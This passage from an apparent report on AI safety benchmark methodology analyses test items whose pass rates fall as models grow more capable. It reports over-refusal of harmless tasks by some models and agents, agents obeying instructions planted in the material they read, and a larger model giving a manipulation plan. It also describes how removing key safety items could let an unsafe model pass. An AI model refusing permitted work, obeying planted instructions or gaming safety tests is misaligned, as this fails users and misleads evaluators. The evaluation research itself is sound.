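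*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on US crime, also attributes the low harm scores of the small model Gemma-2B mainly to refusal. Depending on the type of prompt, between 62.9% and 92.4% of its replies got the lowest harm score. The paper counts these replies as refusals, though some could be failed attempts. But when Gemma-2B did comply, it could write instructions about as specific as those of larger models.

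A harmless version of the same task gives a more direct check. If a model completes it but not the harmful version, inability is an unlikely explanation. *SEAM* (2026) used such pairs to test agents that operate a computer. Five configurations of proprietary models took the harmful action at most 3.6% of the time, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks. The models outside this group completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the harmless tasks and took the harmful action far more often. Of the five, *SEAM* counts only GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort as both safe and useful. It took the harmful action 3.6% of the time and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks.

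A model may have a low completion rate because it is too cautious or because it tends not to act. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), for instance, Command-R rarely made unsafe tool calls, but it also used tools on only 40% of harmless tasks, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Two traits behind one item

Safety training and capability can also pull an item in opposite directions. Suppose that the log-odds of the desired response depend on refusal strictness s and capability c:

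log-odds = a₁s − a₂c + d

Both a₁ and a₂ are positive, and d sets how easy the item is. At a given level of capability, stricter models give the desired response more often. More capable models give it less often than equally strict but less capable ones, perhaps because they succeed more often when they try to comply.

In any group of models, strictness may also vary with capability. Write this as s = βc + e, where β is the average change in strictness per unit of capability and e is the variation in strictness that is independent of capability. Substituting for s gives

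log-odds = (a₁β − a₂)c + a₁e + d

For any fixed e, the curve rises with capability if a₁β is greater than a₂ and falls if a₁β is smaller. Averaging over e makes the curve shallower but can't reverse it, because the curves being averaged either all rise or all fall.

With a₁ = 1.2 and a₂ = 0.8, the direction changes at β = 2/3. The table shows one value of β below 2/3 and one above it, with d and e set to zero.

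| β | a₁β − a₂ | c = −2 | c = 0 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The item is identical in both rows. Even with β = 0.5, strictness increases with capability, but not by enough to stop the desired response from becoming rarer. If developers strengthen the safety training of their most capable models, the desired response can start to become more common with capability, even if the prompt and key stay the same.

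Chen and colleagues found that more capable models gave harmful replies more often in some families and less often in others. The rate of harmful replies rose from 74.2% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 85.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version. In Google's Gemini series, it fell from 64.2% for 2.5 Flash to 50.2% for 2.5 Pro and 39.2% for 3 Pro. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 58.6% for GPT-4o mini to 69.6% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.3% for GPT-5.1.

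Combining developers can even produce a trend that no single developer's models show. With β still at 0.5, suppose one developer has models at c = −1 and c = 0, while another has models at c = 1 and c = 2 and makes them one unit stricter than their capability predicts. The first developer's models give the desired response with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, and the second's with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.69. The probability falls with capability within each developer, yet the second developer's more capable models give the desired response more often than the first's. The reverse, a rise within each developer that disappears when developers are combined, could explain why StrongReject scores rose with size in most model families but not with reasoning ability across 100 models.

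A U-shaped curve can also arise without any inability if β is small among weaker models and large among the newest ones. Evaluators must read the replies to tell the two explanations apart.

The two-trait account can fit almost any trend after the fact, so it needs a separate test. An evaluator could measure strictness on other items and then compare models that are about equally strict. If the more capable models still do worse, capability itself lowers the chance of the desired response, as a positive a₂ implies. If the difference disappears, the more capable models did worse because they were less strict.

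### Better imitation and obedience

Language models first learn to predict text that people have written, including its mistakes. A model that predicts text better may therefore repeat a popular misconception more reliably. Chang gives this as the reason larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in 2022. If so, the decline should fade once developers also train models to give true answers. That fits the later finding that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, so imitation explains early models better than current ones.

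Developers also train models to follow instructions, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully may follow harmful ones too. An example from Deniz and colleagues suggests that this happened with Gemma-3. A user asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down to make them take the blame for the user's own mistake. The 1B model refused and called such exploitation unethical, so its reply evidently didn't result from inability or misunderstanding. The 27B model gave a strong disclaimer and then a step-by-step plan with sample conversations. But a single example picked by the researchers doesn't show how much of Gemma-3's decline has the same cause.

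Evidence from agents is less clear. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, agents obeyed harmful instructions that someone else had placed in the material they were reading at rates of 81.8% to 90.9% across five model settings. Those rates would fit 9 and 10 episodes out of 11, a difference of one episode, so they don't show that more capable agents obey more often.

### Understanding the request and recognising the harm

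A model may also have to understand a request before it can give a harmful answer. In the AIR-Bench audit, for example, some models passed an item about stereotypes because they took a slang word for a woman literally, while models that understood the slang failed it.

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. Misunderstandings fell from 5.4% of replies in the ordinary version of Kimi-VL to 2.2% in the reasoning version, while harmful replies rose from 74.7% to 78.2%. Better understanding could account for nearly all of that increase. From InternVL3-38B to its reasoning counterpart, Skywork-R1V3-38B, misunderstandings fell by only 1.5 points while harmful replies rose by 3.9 points, so something else must have contributed.

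Better understanding can also make a model safer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compared Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus on 300 computer tasks. On some tasks with a disguised threat, Sonnet acted unsafely in all three runs, while Opus consistently refused because its stronger reasoning let it recognize the threat. Both models failed on other tasks.

The desired response to an item can therefore become rarer and then more common as capability increases, if models learn to carry out a task before they learn to recognise the harm in it. This should happen mainly when the harm isn't obvious from the wording. Chen and colleagues tested the same harmful questions in a single image and spread across several, and all five models gave more harmful replies to the multi-image versions. GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies rose from 19.4% to 65.2%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because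 the researchers chose only multi-image versions that had already drawn a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If more capable models gave the desired response less often to bluntly worded requests that every model understands, that would need a different explanation.

### How judges can create or hide a fall

Judges follow different rules for replies that neither help the user nor refuse. The StrongReject benchmark's rubric, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reproduces, counts a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the judge counts garbled or irrelevant text as a refusal only if it clearly declines the request. Neither rubric counts a warning as a refusal if the model goes on to answer.

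These rules can change whether a curve rises or falls. Suppose a weak model refuses 30% of harmful requests, writes unusable text for 40% and complies with 30%. A strong model refuses 50%, complies with 30% after giving a warning, and complies with the remaining 20% without one.

| What earns credit | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply without harmful help | 70% | 50% |
| Refusals only | 30% | 50% |
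| Refusals, unusable text and replies with a warning | 70% | 80% |

The first rule measures how often users get no harmful help, and the second measures how often a model declines. Both are reasonable, though the first gives a falling curve and the second a rising one. The third rule is a mistake because it hides an increase in harmful replies from 30% to 50%.

Real judges can make this mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models (classifiers that screen text for harm) may label harmful text safe if it contains the wording of a refusal. The larger Gemma-3 models often write a disclaimer before harmful content, so a judge with this weakness would understate their decline.

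Safety scores can depend heavily on the judge. When Deniz and colleagues had two judges score the same replies from 20 models, the average safe rate was 75.1% under one and 96.0% under the other. Gaps for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 61.9 points. One reason is that the more lenient judge had no category for some kinds of harm, such as manipulation. The two judges still ranked the models similarly (Kendall's τ = 0.865), so changing the judge would mostly affect the size of a decline rather than its direction. These figures come from the appendix table that conflicts with the main results for Gemma-3 27B, so they need some caution.

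Refusals and harmful replies can also change independently. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna gave successful harmful answers to 2.7% of direct requests and explicitly refused 46.0%. The rest of its replies, about half, were neither. When the same model ran inside a system called DrugAgent, it gave successful harmful answers to 1.3% of requests and refused 8.7%. DrugAgent therefore looks slightly safer than the model alone when judged by harmful answers, but much less safe when judged by refusals. The study detected refusals by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some.

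Scoring can also count an agent's failure as a refusal. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) found that some agents appeared safer on more complex tasks because their planning broke down and the scoring counted this as refusal. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, puts such failures in a separate "Incapable" category so that they don't get full credit. This category makes up 12.5% of the results, but it also includes unnecessary refusals, so its size alone doesn't show how much harm the agents avoided through lack of skill.

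## What should be done with items whose curves fall?

An evaluator can correct an item with a falling curve, count it differently, report it separately or remove it. Removing it makes the scale easier to interpret but can hide the most harmful failures.

Suppose a benchmark has eight items with rising curves and two with falling curves, and model B has more of the trait than model A. The probability of the desired response is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B on each rising item, and 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B on each falling item.

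| Way of comparing the models | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on all ten items | 5.8 | 7.2 | B |
| Total without the falling items | 4.0 | 6.4 | B |
| Total with the falling items re-keyed | 4.2 | 7.6 | B |
| Expected harm if all failures are equally harmful | 4.2 | 2.8 | B |
| Expected harm if failures on falling items are ten times as harmful | 6.0 | 13.6 | A |

B wins on the total, and by more once the evaluator drops the falling items. Re-keying widens the lead again, because it gives B credit for its failures. But if a failure on a falling item does ten times the harm, the expected harm is

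A: 8 × 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 6.0

B: 8 × 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 × 10 = 13.6

The evaluator only needs to know whether the weight is above 2.4. With a weight of w, A's expected harm is 4 + 0.2w and B's is 1.6 + 1.2w, so A is safer when w is above 2.4 and B is safer when it is below. The weight should also reflect how often people make each kind of request. If the requests in the falling items are ten times as harmful but a tenth as common, w is 1 and B is safer.

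### How falling items disappear without a decision

Many evaluators never choose what to do with falling items, because their software handles them automatically. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports that metabench, a method for shortening language-model benchmarks, drops items that hardly vary, are too easy, or correlate weakly with the total score before fitting any model. A falling item usually correlates negatively with the total, so it is dropped too, without anyone having to read it.

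On a mixed benchmark, such a screen removes whichever kind of item is in the minority. The earlier benchmark had 40 requests like the email one and 10 harmless questions like the one about the frozen program. If readiness to refuse drives all the answers, the screen will drop the 10 harmless questions, and a model that refuses everything will go from 80% to a perfect score. If the counts were reversed, the screen would drop the 10 requests like the email one, and a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

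The screen compares an item only with the rest of its own test. It wouldn't flag WMDP's questions on dangerous knowledge for falling as capability rises, because nearly all of them do.

Researchers can also remove items after fitting. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing items with a discrimination of zero because they don't distinguish between models. This is reasonable for items with flat curves, but it can also remove items with falling curves, because a fit that allows only positive discriminations pushes their estimates towards zero. For example, if 77 models have normally distributed trait levels and an item's true discrimination is −1.5, a fit with the log-normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used would give an estimate of roughly 0.1.

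An item with an estimate that low has almost no chance of a place in a shortened test. Such tests usually choose items by Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down a model's trait level:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when the model has an even chance of giving the desired response (P = 0.5), and it grows with the square of the discrimination, a. At P = 0.5, an item with a = 1.5 has information of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56, while an item with a = 0.1 has 0.0025, less than 1/200 as much. An item whose curve rises and then falls also gets a low value, because its fitted curve is nearly flat.

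The information formula squares the discrimination, a, so a falling item with a discrimination of −1.5 is exactly as informative as a rising one with 1.5. Falling items are excluded because a is restricted to positive values.

Lifting the restriction would bring the item back, but failing it would then raise the model's trait estimate. Each answer x moves the estimate in proportion to a(x − P). With a = −1.5 and P = 0.5, a desired response contributes −0.75 and a failure contributes 0.75. The higher estimate is correct if θ is refusal strictness and the failure is a needless refusal. But if people read θ as safety and the failure is a harmful reply, that reply raises the model's safety score.

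### What shortened safety tests achieve

An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. The version that Spagliardi and colleagues used works like this:

1. Start with a trait estimate of zero.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Score the reply and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches its planned length.

They compared the resulting ranking of ten held-out models with the ranking by full score, and averaged the Spearman correlation over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of randomly chosen items.

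| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed | Correlation for random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

These tests use 80% to 99.9% fewer items. Fixed short tests, which give every model the same items, used 99.8% fewer on AIR-Bench and 80% to 92% fewer on the others, except HarmBench. The method failed on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, where the adaptive test still hadn't reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it after about 556.

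Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report similar savings. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive items also reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1% to 3% of the cost. Three fixed tests of 25 items each reproduced the rankings on refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random tests of the same length. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and by 50 items random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

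Short tests are useful for checking a model repeatedly during training, when running a full suite each time would cost too much. But checking that a short test agrees with the full score doesn't show whether it has lost its falling items. In the ten-item example, the full test and the test without the falling items both rank B first, so they agree perfectly. The full score also understates severe failures because it weights every item equally. If 8 of HarmBench's 400 items concern especially severe harm, a model that goes from passing all 8 to failing all 8 loses only two percentage points.

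AIR-Bench's prompts cover 314 categories of risk, and a six-item test can cover at most six of them. The short test still preserves the ranking of models because models that do well in one category tend to do well in others. But a model that became dangerous in a single category would probably get the same score on the short test.

A better check would compare the short test with a measure that the full score doesn't already determine, such as expected harm weighted by severity or the pass rate on the items the short test leaves out. In the ten-item example, either measure would rank A first and expose the problem.

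Evaluators could also reserve places for severe items. Spagliardi and colleagues tried a similar restriction, building fixed tests with about equal numbers of items from each quarter of the difficulty range. At the test lengths in the table, this changed the correlation by between −0.06 and +0.02 compared with unrestricted selection by the same method. Reserving places by severity might have a larger or smaller effect, but the result suggests that a short test can still be useful with quotas.

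On HarmBench, random selection did as well as selection by information, so there is little reason to select by information and risk excluding the falling items. Random selection gives them the same chance of being chosen as any other item, though a very short test may still miss them. If 8 of the 400 items fall, a random test of 17 items has only about a 30% chance of including any of them.

Items that seem useless now may also matter for later models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that items that separated weaker models well often failed to separate stronger ones. Some items had no discrimination among weaker models, because every one of those models got them wrong, but were informative among stronger models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the items in a short test may not stay informative. Keeping the full set and running it occasionally would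 guard against this.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the curve falls, so someone has to read the item and a sample of replies before choosing.

| Remedy | When it is right | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Reviewers agree that the benchmark rewards the wrong response | The prompt, the replies and qualified reviewers |
| Re-key the item | The curve falls throughout, and the score describes a tendency such as strictness | A stated direction for the scale, but no new data |
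| Move it to its own scale | Several falling items test the same thing, such as over-refusal | Enough similar items on which models differ |
| Fit several traits | The item depends on more than one trait | Many varied models, and discriminations that can take either sign |
| Use a non-monotone model | The desired response lies between two opposite failures | Many models, or limits that come from outside the responses |
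| Report it separately with a severity weight | The key is right and a failure does unusual harm | Estimates of severity and frequency, and repeated attempts |

Re-keying an over-refusal item swaps its 1s and 0s, just as correcting a wrong key does, but it deliberately gives credit for needless refusals instead of fixing a mistake. A score that includes re-keyed items would therefore mislead people who read a leaderboard as a ranking by safety.

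Developers of tests for people often treat a low item-total correlation as a reason to discuss an item. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) describes a test of how well students understand flight. Its developers took items with a correlation below 0.15 to experts. They kept some items with negatively correlated parts, because removing one part of a question can change the difficulty of the rest. They also considered whether an item had correlated well in another dataset.

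A separate scale works best when the evaluator can say in advance what the items have in common. Besides their three-way split of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues tried dividing it into seven areas of harm. The seven-way split predicted held-out responses only slightly better than the three-way split, with a log-loss of 0.255 against 0.258, and used 324 more parameters. A few broad scales may therefore be enough. But two falling items, as in the example, are too few to form their own scale.

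Fitting several traits lets an item's curve rise with one trait and fall with another, but current samples have barely enough models to do this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted up to about 25,000 parameters to the answers of 134 models. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood for held-out models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but two traits gave the best BIC. With 81 models, Stewart and colleagues found that anywhere from two to ten traits predicted about equally well when each item could depend on all of them.

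Ai2's fit to 100 models correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by how they would do on randomly held-out items. A fit with several traits is therefore more useful for explaining why an item's curve falls than for producing a leaderboard. It also doesn't determine how to weigh the traits against one another.

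Non-monotone models suit fewer items. A two-sided curve fits the novelist's request. The map in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* is more flexible, but it can describe a falling curve without explaining why it falls. The evaluator still has to decide whether the failures matter.

Separate reporting with a severity weight is the only remedy in the table that accounts for how much harm a failure does. Evaluators usually keep scores that omit this information. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category, so a slightly flawed reply and a fully harmful one both got 0. IRT models for graded scores exist, but Stewart and colleagues point out that they add several thresholds per item, all of which would have to be estimated from the same small group of models. An evaluator can avoid estimating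 these thresholds by keeping the judge's original grades and reporting them without fitting a curve.

When a test has only a few severe items, each one also needs more than one attempt. If A and B try the two falling items in the example once, A will outscore B only about 75% of the time. With ten attempts per item, A should pass about 18 of 20 and B about 8, which would leave little doubt that A does better on these two prompts. The evaluator would still need more prompts to know whether A is also better on others like them.

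### Should evaluators remove falling items?

The argument for removing these items is that ranking models by total score has no clear justification if a higher total sometimes means more of the trait and sometimes less. Hardy and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the most suspicious items, fixing or removing the bad ones, rescoring the models and repeating the process.

Correcting or removing falling items usually improves an ability test, because most of them are errors, as Land and Bikel's audit found. Truong and colleagues flagged items on nine benchmarks and report that 84% of those flagged had evident flaws on the benchmark where flagging was most accurate. Even a few bad items can change a ranking. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers revised the roughly 5% of questions that were invalid.

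Leaving wrong keys in place may also raise the scores of models that have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, which scores replies to help train other models, agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged on preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have trained on the benchmark's data or on something similar, but the responses alone can't show which.

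These figures support reviewing flagged items more than removing them automatically. If Land and Bikel had deleted all 874 flagged items without reading them, they would have lost about 166 with defensible keys. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, researchers read items with negative discrimination and found no clear pattern on most benchmarks, so some of those curves may have fallen by chance.

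Falling items may also be much less likely to be errors on safety tests, because strong models can agree on a harmful response. A falling item with a correct key may be the most important result in the benchmark, and deleting it would remove the evidence that more capable models behave worse. Mistaken deletions can also do more damage on safety tests, because a severe harm may have only one or two items, whereas an arithmetic test would still have hundreds of questions similar to the one deleted.

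The argument about the meaning of the scale justifies leaving an item out of the total, but not out of the published results. An evaluator can rank models on the items that form a coherent scale and report the models' results on the falling items next to the ranking. In the example, readers would see that B leads by 6.4 to 4.0 on the main scale but fails 60% of the time on the two items where failure does the most harm. Deletion makes sense for items that can't be fixed, such as prompts that break off partway through.

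Ai2 warns that someone could also use the estimates that identify a benchmark's most informative safety questions to remove those questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. It notes that existing tools make this possible, and judges that greater transparency about what each question measures is worth the risk.

Falling items would give such a person an easy excuse. In the example, dropping them raises B's pass rate from 72% to 80% and lowers A's from 58% to 50%, and B's developer could cite a standard screen that flags both items. Evaluators can make this harder by setting the removal rules before they see any model's scores and by publishing every model's results on the removed items. They can publish these results without releasing the prompts, which developers might use for training.
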